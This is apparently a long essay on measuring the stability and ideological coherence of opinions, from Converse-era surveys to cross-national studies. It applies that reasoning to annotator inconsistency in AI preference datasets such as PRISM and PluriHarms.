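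The correction requires an estimate of reliability, which researchers can get by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating their answers. If people remember their first answers, the estimate will be too high and the correction too small. If some of them have really changed their minds, the estimate will be too low and the correction too large.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that a 5% repetition rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project in which each annotator rates 2,000 items. The minimum number of repeats would be a bigger burden in a dataset like Community Alignment, where the median annotator made 67 choices and 15 repeats would take up more than a fifth of them. Fewer repeats per person would be enough to estimate the reliability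 of the group, but not of each person.

The other approach is to ask several questions about each issue and average the answers, so that random errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average follows the same formula as alpha, with the reliability of a single question in place of r̄. If one question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8, and the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.32. A high alpha is desirable here because the questions are all supposed to measure the same opinion.

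*Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combines 1,299 questions from many surveys into separate scales for social, economic and other attitudes. The social scale had a reliability of 0.75 and the economic scale 0.69, so correcting their correlation for random error means dividing it by about 0.72, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This changes the median country's correlation from −0.015 to −0.021, so random error can't explain why it is so close to zero.

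Dividing by the same number would raise the American correlation from 0.70 to 0.97, which is hard to believe. The two reliabilities are averages over people in all the countries, and they may be too low for Americans, who might have answered more questions than most. Because noise lowers correlations, a group can also look more coherent only because its members' answers are less noisy. Before comparing people with high and low political interest, Ibrahim and colleagues checked that the scales were about equally precise for both groups.

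It can be unclear whom a corrected correlation describes. Suppose half the public has settled opinions on two issues, with a correlation of 0.4 between them, and the other half answers both questions by tossing a coin. Reliability is 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.2, and the corrected correlation is 0.4, which describes only the half with settled opinions. If everyone instead answers by sampling from a mixture of considerations, as Zaller and Feldman proposed, the corrected figure describes the correlation between people's average leanings. In either case, a reward model trains on the uncorrected answers.

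The correction can also go badly wrong if errors on different issues are related. An annotator in a bad mood may mark down every answer she reads, which makes her views on separate issues look more closely connected than they are. The correction then exaggerates the connection further, because it divides by a number below 1.

### The inconsistency ratio

Most preference datasets contain no repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues developed a measure that does not need them, which they call the inconsistency ratio:

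ratio = variance of a person's ratings within one harm theme / expected variance of a random group of that person's ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues applied a variance ratio to PluriHarms, whose prompts fall under 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. Three language models assigned the prompts to themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They calculated the ratio when an annotator had rated at least five prompts in a theme. For the denominator, they repeatedly drew random groups of the same size from all of that annotator's ratings and averaged the variances. They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured or stable preferences, a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a ratio well above 1 as pronounced instability.

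Suppose an annotator gives scores of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100 to five prompts about harm to children. The average is 90, and the squared distances from it add up to 250. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of ratings) gives a variance of 62.5. The ratio divides this by the average variance of many random groups of her ratings, which is almost exactly the variance of all her ratings together, so the latter can be used instead. If that is 1,000, the ratio is about 0.06.

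The shortcut also makes it clearer that the ratio is low when a person's ratings vary much less within a theme than overall. Someone who thinks harm to children is always serious and breaches of privacy rarely are will have a low ratio. Someone who judges each prompt by how severe the harm would be, whatever its theme, won't necessarily have one.

Such a person might rate five prompts about privacy, ranging from a question about cookie settings to a request for help with stalking, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. These ratings have a variance of 1,000. If the other themes contain a similar range of mild and severe prompts, all her ratings together will also have a variance of about 1,000, so her ratio will be about 1. She might give exactly the same scores a month later, but someone who moved the slider at random would also get a ratio of about 1. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether an annotator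 carefully applied a consistent principle or had no preferences at all.

The measure can also overstate coherence. An annotator who gives 100 to every prompt that mentions a password will have very low variance on privacy, even if she never reads the rest of the prompt.

Because everyone in PluriHarms rated the same prompts, a researcher could add a second check by correlating each person's ratings with the average ratings of the other 99. The annotator who judges by severity would probably score high, and the random one would score near zero. But this check would underrate someone with firm but unusual views about which harms are severe, so repeated items would be a better test for her.

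Measuring coherence across issues requires comparing annotators with one another, for example to see whether those who are stricter about privacy also tend to be stricter about self-harm. Even a perfect version of the ratio would not measure this.

### Turning ratings into positions on issues

A person's survey answer about refugees can be recorded directly as their position on the issue. But a rating of 80 for a chatbot's answer about refugees doesn't show which side the answer took, so someone first has to code the political direction of each answer. One option is a scale from −1 for very liberal to +1 for very conservative. If an annotator chooses an answer coded 0.6 over one coded −0.2, her choice scores +0.8, in the conservative direction. If she next chooses an answer coded −0.1 over one coded 0.5, that choice scores −0.6, in the liberal direction. Her position on the issue is the average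 of the two scores, 0.1, which is slightly conservative.

Mistakes in this coding weaken correlations in the same way as annotators' mistakes. If the coder gets the direction of one choice in five wrong, independently on each issue, a correlation of 0.4 between single choices falls to 0.14. If everyone judged the same two answers, a mistake about them reverses every entry in that issue's column. Ibrahim and colleagues checked the direction of each item they pooled because a reversed item still produces plausible numbers, which would not reveal the error.

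The coder must also decide which positions on different issues belong on the same side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* recoded support for or opposition to each policy as liberal or conservative, after which all the correlations were positive. A different coding could change the result. If a researcher reversed five of the ten issues in the earlier example, the average correlation would drop from 0.2 to −0.02, and alpha from 0.71 to −0.28. The first component's share and the prediction accuracy would stay the same, so these measures are safer when nobody knows in advance which views go together.

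An annotator's choice may have little to do with politics. If a model's liberal answers tend to be longer, people who like long answers will look liberal on every issue. The best remedy is to write pairs of answers that take different positions but are otherwise as similar as possible.

Rating scales cause a further problem, because some people give high scores to nearly everything. Suppose people's views on two issues are unrelated, but their generosity as raters varies as much as their views do. Generosity alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between their ratings. Subtracting each person's average rating removes generosity but creates a negative correlation, which is −0.11 for ten unrelated issues and −1 for two. It is usually better to compare a person's ratings of two answers to the same prompt, since generosity raises both.

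People also differ in how much of the scale they use, so the same gap between ratings can be large for one person and small for another. Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings of similar prompts as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. When they required a difference of at least twice the standard deviation of the annotator's own differences, the share of inconsistent pairs in PRISM fell from 54% to 21%.

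The table will also have many gaps, because annotators see different prompts. If a dataset covers ten issues and each person judges a random four, only 13% of people judge both issues in any given pair. With 1,500 annotators, each correlation would rest on about 200 people, and chance would typically move it by about 0.07 in either direction. Correlations from different sets of people may also be incompatible. A researcher might find 0.8 between immigration and taxes, 0.8 between taxes and guns, and −0.5 between immigration and guns, although no single population could have all three. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* asked each participant about only four issues, and attributes the clusters in its plot of the first two components to this design rather than to real groups of people.

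The gaps in PRISM's data aren't random, because participants chose their own topics. Those who brought up abortion probably cared about it more than most, and Converse found stronger connections between issues in people with real opinions. A correlation between views on abortion and taxes among participants who raised both might therefore overstate the coherence of all PRISM participants. Identical ratings may also reflect opposite views, because a participant who asks how to protect access to abortion will read different answers from one who asks how to restrict it.

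Survey researchers can partly compensate for the gaps. Only 134 of the 1,299 questions that Ibrahim and colleagues combined appeared in more than one survey programme, but every pair of programmes shared at least one question. A statistical model used these shared questions to put all the others on the same scale. It estimated how strongly the answers to each question depended on a person's position, and which positions went with which answers. It could then estimate the position of anyone who had answered any two or more questions.

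Developers could link annotators in a similar way if enough of them judged a common set of prompts. But the method assumes that each question works the same way for everyone. When Ibrahim and colleagues fitted the social scale separately in five world regions, the strengths of the questions' connections to the scale had a median correlation of only 0.28 between regions. Community Alignment has shared prompts, but its minimum of ten judges per prompt is probably too few to show whether a prompt works the same way in Brazil and India.

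## What opinion surveys find

Survey researchers avoid many of these gaps because they usually ask everyone the same questions and record each person's position directly. They have measured coherence across issues since the 1950s, mostly in the United States. Their results depend heavily on whose answers they compare and on whether they use single answers or averages of many.

### The public and candidates for Congress

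Converse compared a national sample of American adults with candidates in the 1958 elections to Congress. Both groups answered similar questions about four domestic issues (government help with jobs, federal aid to education, federal housing, and fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments abroad and isolationism). He also recorded which party each person preferred. These are his average values of gamma, ignoring sign:

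| | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' views on a domestic and a foreign issue were about as closely connected as the public's views on two domestic issues. The gap between candidates and the public was even wider in how closely party preference was connected with views on issues. For federal housing, that connection was 0.68 among candidates and 0.18 in the public. The public sample included educated and politically active people in their normal numbers, so the public's averages probably overstate how coherent everyone else's views are.

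Some opinions were connected in opposite directions among candidates and the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour an active foreign policy (0.35), but members of the public who favoured one were slightly less likely to favour the other (−0.17). Guessing voters' opinions on these issues from the candidates' pattern would therefore have been less accurate than assuming no connection.

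The public appeared more coherent than the candidates on one pair of issues. Its views on school desegregation and on fair treatment in jobs and housing had a gamma of 0.57, higher than for any pair of issues summarized in the table. The nearest equivalent among candidates was 0.31. Converse thought that because both questions plainly concerned the same visible group, people could answer them from their feelings about Black Americans without knowing much about policy. The comparison is imperfect, because the candidates were asked whether segregated schools should receive federal aid, and some opposed federal aid to any school. Converse left out those who said so, about 7% of the sample, but others may have answered for the same reason without saying so.

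Candidates may also have had more reason to sound consistent. An experiment by Coppock and Green suggests that political elites may be more likely to be chided for expressing inconsistent positions. If so, some of the candidates' coherence came from social pressure, and they may not have thought harder than voters about how the issues relate.

### Unstable answers

Converse's repeated interviews between 1956 and 1960 seemed to explain why the public's coefficients were so low. Only about 65% of people took the same side of a typical question in two consecutive interviews, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.30 if the question divides the public evenly. Converse estimated 90% for members of Congress, or a correlation of 0.80, but he inferred this from their voting records rather than from repeated interviews.

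Stability also varied by subject. People's party loyalties were far more stable than their answers on any policy. Converse found this ironic, since in theory people support a party because of its policies. Among the policy questions, answers were most stable on school desegregation, fair treatment of Black Americans and guaranteed jobs. They changed more on foreign aid, and most on whether to leave housing and electric power to private business.

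The political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many people had no opinion to report. The best-known reply came from another political scientist, Christopher Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that people's opinions were much more stable than their survey answers, because the questions measured those opinions imprecisely.

Three interviews make it possible to estimate how much of the instability is error. Suppose each answer combines a true opinion with random error, the errors in different interviews are unrelated, and the reliability of the question stays the same. Error then lowers the correlation between any two interviews by the same factor, while real changes of mind accumulate over time. If opinions drift gradually, it follows that

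reliability = r(1956, 1958) × r(1958, 1960) / r(1956, 1960)

In Converse's data, the three correlations were about equal. If all of them are 0.30, the reliability is 0.30 × 0.30 / 0.30, or 0.30. Dividing the correlations by this figure gives a correlation of 1 between true opinions in different years. On this reading, nobody changed their mind in four years, and all the instability was measurement error.

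Converse's model accounts for the same correlations by assuming that 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% answer at random. His test on the question about private business seems to support this model, since the 1958 answers of people who had just switched sides did not help predict their 1960 answers. However, the same result could occur even if everyone had an opinion.

Suppose instead that everyone has a lasting leaning, with half of people giving the liberal answer 77% of the time and the other half giving the conservative answer 77% of the time. Someone who switched sides between her first two answers has given one of each kind, and their order doesn't indicate which way she leans. Her second answer therefore doesn't help predict her third. The same is true for any mixture of leanings, as long as each person's leaning stays fixed and every answer is either liberal or conservative.

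The two models also give the same results for everyone else. In both, about 65% of people take the same side in two interviews, and the correlation between the second and third answers of people who have not switched is 0.46. When answers have only two sides, a spread of leanings need not spoil the fit on this question, though Converse thought it would. His test is good evidence that few people were changing their minds in a lasting way, but much weaker evidence that people with unstable answers had no opinions.

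Better support for Converse's view comes from people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalties, so the questions could measure an opinion well when someone cared about the issue. Converse argued that researchers were wrong to treat reliability as a property of the question alone, since the same question can be reliable for one person and useless for another. A defender of the measurement-error account could answer that people who care about an issue also find questions about it less vague, but that would concede that the error depends partly on the person.

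Converse called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public". He estimated the size of eight such groups and found that none included a clear majority of voters. The smallest, for the question about private business, included fewer than 20%. The groups overlapped less than one might expect: someone could have firm opinions about racial policy and none about foreign aid, or the reverse. Still, more than five times as many people belonged to all eight groups as would by chance.

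### Averaging many answers

If random error makes single answers unstable, averaging the answers to many questions should help. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, did this within broad areas such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The averages were stable and well structured. Their stability rose steadily with the number of questions and could approach that of party identification. The averages also explained people's presidential votes much better than single answers did.

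If answers to each of ten questions have a correlation of 0.30 with answers to the same question in a later interview, and all ten questions measure the same opinion, the average of the ten answers has a correlation of 0.81 with the later average. People who seem to answer single questions almost at random can therefore look very consistent when their answers are averaged, without anyone having changed.

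This is strong evidence against the claim that the public's answers contain little real opinion, but weaker evidence that most people have opinions. Suppose that 30% of people answer every economic question according to a fixed leaning, and the other 70% toss a coin each time. The coin-tossers' averages fall close to the middle, while the others' are at the two ends. If the survey is repeated, the two ten-question averages also have a correlation of 0.81, although most people have no opinion. To tell whether most people have opinions or only a minority do, researchers need to know whether the averages are stable for most people or only for some.

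A stable general leaning also doesn't guarantee a stable opinion on a particular policy. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018), who defend Converse's side of the dispute, say the averaging result shows stable opinions at least in broad "issue domains". Someone could consistently want the government to do more about the economy without having any settled view on rent control. Averaging would reveal the leaning, but the person's answer to a single question about rent control would still be unreliable.

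Researchers still disagree about how coherent public opinion is. In *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* (2015), Freeze and Montgomery argue that the public's apparent instability and incoherence are overstated. According to Sabin-Miller and colleagues, Donald Kinder and Nathan Kalmoe revisited Converse's work in 2017 and concluded that his thesis still held. Kalmoe also argues that only the most politically sophisticated people have views that fit the liberal–conservative framework, but John Jost and his colleagues think that most people's preferences can usefully be understood in left–right terms, whether or not those people realise it.

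Some of this conflict comes from comparing averages with single answers. In Sabin-Miller and colleagues' survey, where people placed themselves on the liberal–conservative scale accounted for 61% of the variance in their average agreement with ten policy positions. This close connection fits Jost's view, but the individual policies often followed different patterns. People across the scale broadly agreed with the liberal position on global trade and corporate regulation. On abortion, liberals gave similar answers, while conservatives' answers varied widely. Someone who knew where a person stood on the scale could therefore predict the ten-policy average quite well and still make many mistakes about particular policies.

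### Opinions outside the left–right scale

The dispute over measurement error is about whether people's opinions are real, which is a separate question from whether they are ideological. To separate the two, researchers can divide the variation in answers to a survey question into ideology (the part that follows a person's general left–right position), idiosyncrasy (stable opinion that does not follow it) and instability (the part that changes from one interview to the next).

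In a simple version, every issue depends on ideology to the same degree, and people's idiosyncratic opinions on different issues are unrelated. If the total variance of each answer is 1, then

correlation between the same question at two times = ideology + idiosyncrasy

correlation between two different issues = ideology

Converse's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance in answers comes from ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability. The public's average gamma across all pairs of the seven issues was about 0.16, which for evenly split yes-or-no questions is equivalent to a Pearson correlation of about 0.08. Using a correlation of 0.30 between answers to the same question at two times, ideology would account for 8% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 22% and instability for 70%. The exact shares are unreliable because they depend on the conversion from gamma, and a single left–right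 scale may be too simple. But idiosyncrasy would disappear only if answers on different issues correlated as strongly as repeated answers to one question, and they correlated much less.

With the instability removed, the correlation between opinions on two issues would be 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, which is still too low to call the public ideological. Converse could therefore be right that the public's opinions are only loosely organised along a left–right line, even if Achen is right that most instability is error.

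Averaging a person's answers across issues hides their idiosyncratic opinions. With the same shares, ideology explains 8% of the variance in a single answer but 47% of the variance in the average of ten answers on different issues, because it pushes all ten in the same direction. Idiosyncrasy falls from 22% to 13%, because a person's unusual opinions partly cancel out. The average is a better measure of ideology than any single answer, but a worse guide to what the person wants on a particular issue.

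Suppose a man who is conservative on most subjects has wanted free university education for twenty years, because he had to leave school to support his family. A statistical model that predicts his opinions from his position on a left–right scale will get this one wrong every time. A researcher who treats everything outside the scale as noise would discard a real opinion. Asking the man about university fees repeatedly would show that he keeps giving the same answer.

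David Broockman argued in 2016 that people with a mix of liberal and conservative views are not necessarily moderates, although averaging their views can make them look that way. For example, on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), a woman who wants small adjustments to current policy on both immigration and taxes would score 0 on each. A woman who wants to end immigration and double taxes on the rich would score +2 and −2. Both average 0, but a government that made small adjustments on both issues would satisfy the first woman and disappoint the second on both.

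Sabin-Miller and colleagues found that for every 10 points further right people placed themselves, their average position on the ten policies was only about 5 points further right. Many people who called themselves strongly liberal or conservative therefore looked more moderate when the researchers averaged their policy views. Some of the difference may have arisen because the two scales had different labels. But part of it could come from people with mixed views, who took strong positions on both sides and can have the same average as people who took mild positions throughout.

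### Change in the United States

Converse's data on candidates and voters are nearly seventy years old, and American parties have changed a great deal since they were collected. By the 1970s, researchers had already reported higher constraint. Rapoport (1978) described a dispute over whether the increase was real. The organisation running the main election survey had changed its question wording after 1960, and some researchers argued that this had produced the apparent increase. The share of people who gave non-ideological answers when discussing politics was also almost exactly the same in 1968 as in 1956.

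More recently, Baumann and colleagues analysed 67 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters that had 4,270 respondents that year. They kept questions that recorded both which side people took and how strongly, and excluded those about parties and candidates. The average correlation between two questions was about 0.2, apparently counting negative correlations as positive. With a sample this large, chance alone would produce an average of only about 0.01.

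The average covers a wide range of correlations, so conclusions about American opinion drawn from a single pair of issues would depend heavily on the pair chosen. Views on trade agreements and on the use of military force had a correlation of 0.02. For views on building a wall on the Mexican border and on which bathrooms transgender people should use, it was 0.44, though the two policies have little in common.

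The average of 0.2 can't be compared directly with Converse's figures for the public, because the coefficients differ. For evenly split yes-or-no questions, a Pearson correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to a gamma of about 0.38, more than twice the public's average of 0.16 in 1958. This suggests that coherence increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the two surveys covered different issues and offered different answer options, and some of the 67 questions were closely related.

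Iannucci and colleagues made a better comparison by applying one measure to ANES surveys from 2004 to 2020. They found that alignment across all eight topics they covered (seven issues and party identification) rose. In 2004 the most closely aligned pair was abortion and LGBT rights, which many people see as related moral questions. By 2020 it was gun access and immigration, and this pair was more closely aligned than any pair had been in 2004.

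Party preference also became a good guide to people's whole combination of views. Alignment scores normally fall when researchers add another topic, because people have one more chance to depart from the pattern. But from 2012 onwards, adding party preference to any three issues raised the score. People may have learned packages of opinions from parties, or they may have moved to the party that already matched their opinions. The rise in alignment does not show which happened more often.

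### Other countries

People's social and economic positions are far more strongly correlated in the United States than in most countries. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated both from many surveys, then correlated them within each of 83 countries. The median correlation was almost exactly zero. It was above 0.1 in only nineteen countries and above 0.2 in nine. The United States had the highest, at 0.70, followed by Canada at 0.46, Germany at 0.44, and Finland and Switzerland at 0.35. Except for one South American country, the nineteen above 0.1 were wealthy, long-established democracies, much like the countries where researchers had usually studied constraint.

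A low correlation can also mean that views are connected in the opposite direction. In fourteen countries, socially conservative people tended to be further left on economics, with correlations below −0.1. Austria's was −0.47, based on more than 10,000 people who typically answered about ten or more questions on each subject. Knowing an Austrian's social views therefore helps predict their economic views, but someone who assumed the American pattern would predict the wrong side.

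Ibrahim and colleagues found support for Converse's claim that coherence is greatest among people who follow politics, but only in some countries. They divided each country's respondents into thirds by political interest. In the eleven countries that showed coherence and had the necessary data, the median correlation was 0.12 in the least interested third, 0.20 in the middle and 0.36 in the most interested. In the other 63 countries it was close to zero in all three groups. To check that the pattern did not come from how they chose the countries, they classified the countries using half of the respondents and measured the differences in the other half, with much the same result.

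In the United States the three figures were 0.15, 0.30 and 0.54. All are below the overall American correlation of 0.70, which is odd because combining groups normally gives a figure within their range. The political-interest data most likely covered a different mix of American respondents, so the 0.70 may depend heavily on which surveys the answers came from.

The results for other countries also have weaknesses. The economic scale has few questions, and in many countries it has only one, about redistribution. As noted earlier, the questions on the social scale also worked quite differently from region to region. Some of the near-zero correlations could therefore arise because the scales suit Western politics better than local politics.

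It is still unclear why public opinion is more coherent in some countries than in others. Across 80 countries, Ibrahim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between the spread of party positions and the coherence of public opinion. This gives little support to the idea that people learn to combine social and economic views when parties are far apart and offer clear packages. But with so few countries, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.31 or more, so they could rule out a strong effect but not a modest one.

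### A fair benchmark for preference data

Perfect consistency would be an unreasonable standard for preference data, since even candidates for Congress did not meet it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using the spread of results across countries instead. A group whose social and economic views are unrelated would be unusual in the United States but typical worldwide. Researchers should therefore compare annotators with the public of their own country, preferably with people who have a similar interest in politics, because annotators who follow politics closely could look unusually coherent for reasons unrelated to the rating task.

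The benchmark must also use the same number of answers per person as the data it is compared with. An average correlation of 0.2 between single answers and a correlation of 0.70 between two scales could easily describe the same public. If every pair of twenty questions has a correlation of 0.2, and a researcher averages ten into a social scale and the other ten into an economic scale, the two scales correlate at about 0.71. For Americans, 0.2 is thus a reasonable starting point for single judgements on a broad mix of issues, while 0.70 would suit only scales built from many judgements.

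Even the 0.2 figure depends on the issues chosen, so the best design would ask annotators ordinary survey questions on the same issues as the answers they rate. It would use the same number of items on each issue and repeat some of the survey questions and some of the ratings. The survey answers would show how coherent the annotators are when they state their opinions directly. The repeats would show how much of any difference in coherence between the survey answers and the ratings arises because the ratings are less reliable.

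## What preference datasets show about individual annotators

Preference datasets rarely repeat questions deliberately, so researchers must look for accidental repeats, such as the three identical greetings that one PRISM participant rated. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for such cases and argue from the results that many annotations may not reflect real preferences. Most of their tests concern stability and framing consistency, not coherence across issues.

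### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair of prompts rated by the same person. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. They required a score of at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice.

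| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs (at least 15 points apart) | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference between the two ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

In PRISM, the median annotator's rate of inconsistent pairs is almost three times the pooled rate. This can happen when a few people supply most of the pairs. If nine annotators each have one consistent and one inconsistent pair, and a tenth has 72 consistent pairs, the median rate is 50% but the pooled rate is 10%.

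The median and the average difference probably come from a much larger pool of pairs than the 20% inconsistency rate does. If the 547 consistent pairs differed by 5 points on average, the 136 inconsistent ones would have to differ by an average of 99 points, the full length of PRISM's scale, for the overall average to be 23.7. The larger pool is probably the one in a robustness check, where Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent.

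The PluriHarms median of 36.7% probably comes from a larger pool too. It matches eleven in thirty, and lowering the similarity threshold to 0.60 gives exactly thirty pairs per annotator. Most annotators rated seven similar pairs, so a typical rate would be two in seven (29%) or three in seven (43%).

The larger PRISM pool may not measure inconsistency. Participants rated up to four answers to the same opening message, so the pool may include pairs of ratings that share a prompt. In those pairs, a gap of 15 points may only mean that the person liked one answer better, which is what participants were asked to judge. The share of inconsistent pairs also barely changes with prompt similarity, from 54.0% at a threshold of 0.60 to 54.8% at 1.00. If people were judging the prompts, identical prompts should get closer ratings than loosely related ones.

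The smaller selection has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers.

### Repeated answers in PRISM

To remove this problem, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They then judged the probable cause of each.

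| Judged cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt), rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A chatbot's suggestion to change the subject during a discussion of slavery, rated 90 and 59 |
| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the answer | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
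| Real preference that has not settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to the 44 cases in the sample, which were all included because their ratings conflicted. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common each cause is among annotations in general. Twenty-five non-attitudes would be half of all exact repeats if there were 50, but only 5% if there were 500.

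The labels also depend on a judgement about the content. Ghafouri and colleagues treated the lack of any plausible basis for a preference as a reason to label a case a non-attitude. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges received that label, which they see as support for their categories, but this pattern follows largely from their own rules.

Some of these ratings may have been more reasonable than they look. A participant who uses the slider to compare the answers on the screen could give a plain greeting 100 when the other replies are worse and 10 when they are better. The participant who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have done this. Those three ratings also form three pairs, so one person's ratings of a greeting may account for three of the 44 cases.

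A few careless annotators are unlikely to have caused all the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently. Occasional inattention by careful annotators is still possible, and seems the likeliest reason for giving a high score to a reply that only repeats the question.

The main limitation for contested issues is that only four of the 44 cases involved ethical, political or moral content. Ghafouri and colleagues judged none of those four to be a non-attitude. Someone with no real preference between two ratings of a greeting may still have a firm opinion about euthanasia.

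### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of prompts. They judged that the prompts in three pairs made the same request in different words, so a large difference between someone's two ratings would suggest that the wording had influenced them.

| Request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
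|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%). The reactor pair, which one annotator rated 100 and 0, is the least clearly equivalent. One version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, and annotators as a group rated the first about 15 points higher. Some may have thought the second request had a less dangerous purpose, and so rated the two differently because they saw a difference in substance.

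The pair about reverse-engineering is better evidence of individual inconsistency. The two versions have almost equal average scores, so annotators did not generally see one as worse, yet more than a fifth of them scored the two over 30 points apart.

In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to get a higher rating. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for a more graphic story about cruelty to a cat. Annotators rated the other prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 comparisons. Some of these reversals are hard to defend, such as a rating of 100 for the milder story and 6 for the more graphic one. Others may be reasonable. One prompt about self-injury added that the user wanted to avoid the risks, which Ghafouri and colleagues took as a sign of good intent, but an annotator could have suspected a pretext.

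In 106 comparisons, annotators rated the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected. Ghafouri and colleagues classify these as consistent in the framing test. But the earlier count of 240 inconsistent pairs includes them, because it covers the same 673 comparisons and counts every difference of 15 points or more. So in about 44% of those 240 pairs, the annotator responded as the researchers thought a sensible person should. The 16.7% figure is a better estimate of sensitivity to wording, although it is based on three pairs that a single researcher judged equivalent.

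Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs. Two of them (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. The average shift was 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with so few large changes. The survey is too small to add much evidence.

### Consistency and strictness

Ghafouri and colleagues then used the inconsistency ratio, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a harm theme with how much they vary overall. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1, so their ratings varied less within themes than in random groups of prompts. Annotators did not divide clearly into good and bad. The half with lower ratios, whom Ghafouri and colleagues call more consistent, rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between a person's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65.

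They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. But random error on a scale that ends at 100 could produce the same pattern. Suppose an annotator thinks a prompt deserves 95, but her rating is off by 30 points in a random direction. She rates it either 65 or 100, because she cannot give 125, so her average rating is 82.5. On dangerous prompts, a noisier annotator will look more lenient even if she shares everyone else's view of the danger.

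Strictness could also lower the ratio without any difference in stability. In a dataset where half the prompts are harmless and everyone rates those at 0, a lenient annotator might rate the five prompts in each harm theme at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter annotator would add 40 points to each, but the scale stops at 100, so she gives 90 once and 100 four times. The stricter annotator's ratio would be about 0.01 and the lenient one's about 0.19, although both might repeat every rating exactly a month later. The real correlation may also have other causes, but these examples show why it doesn't establish that less stable annotators are more permissive.

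Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether annotators' age, income, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics predicted the ratio. None explained much, so developers could not easily use them to screen out people with high ratios in advance. Differences between harm themes accounted for more than four times as much variance in the ratio as differences between annotators, which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on which prompts a theme contains.

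To test whether annotators' consistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changes the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. But in their detailed results, 17 labels (11.3% of the 150 prompts) changed when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when panels came only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons.

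Even the 11.3% needs a baseline, because PluriHarms contains many disputed prompts by design. If 52 of 100 annotators rate a prompt above 50, removing half of the 100 at random will reverse the majority about a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many labels random removal would change. They also say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators would improve a reward model.

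Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on richer statistical models, with separate parameters for each annotator, to handle these errors. They say a single model of noise would treat an answer with no preference behind it like an answer that depends on the wording, although the two need different remedies. That difference is a good reason to repeat and reword some items. They add that standard models are badly suited to errors that lean in one direction, but a model that accounted for the ends of the scale would predict some leaning of this kind.

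### The same kidney question in ten sessions

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence on stability because its experiment repeated questions by design. People recruited online chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many relatives depended on them. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

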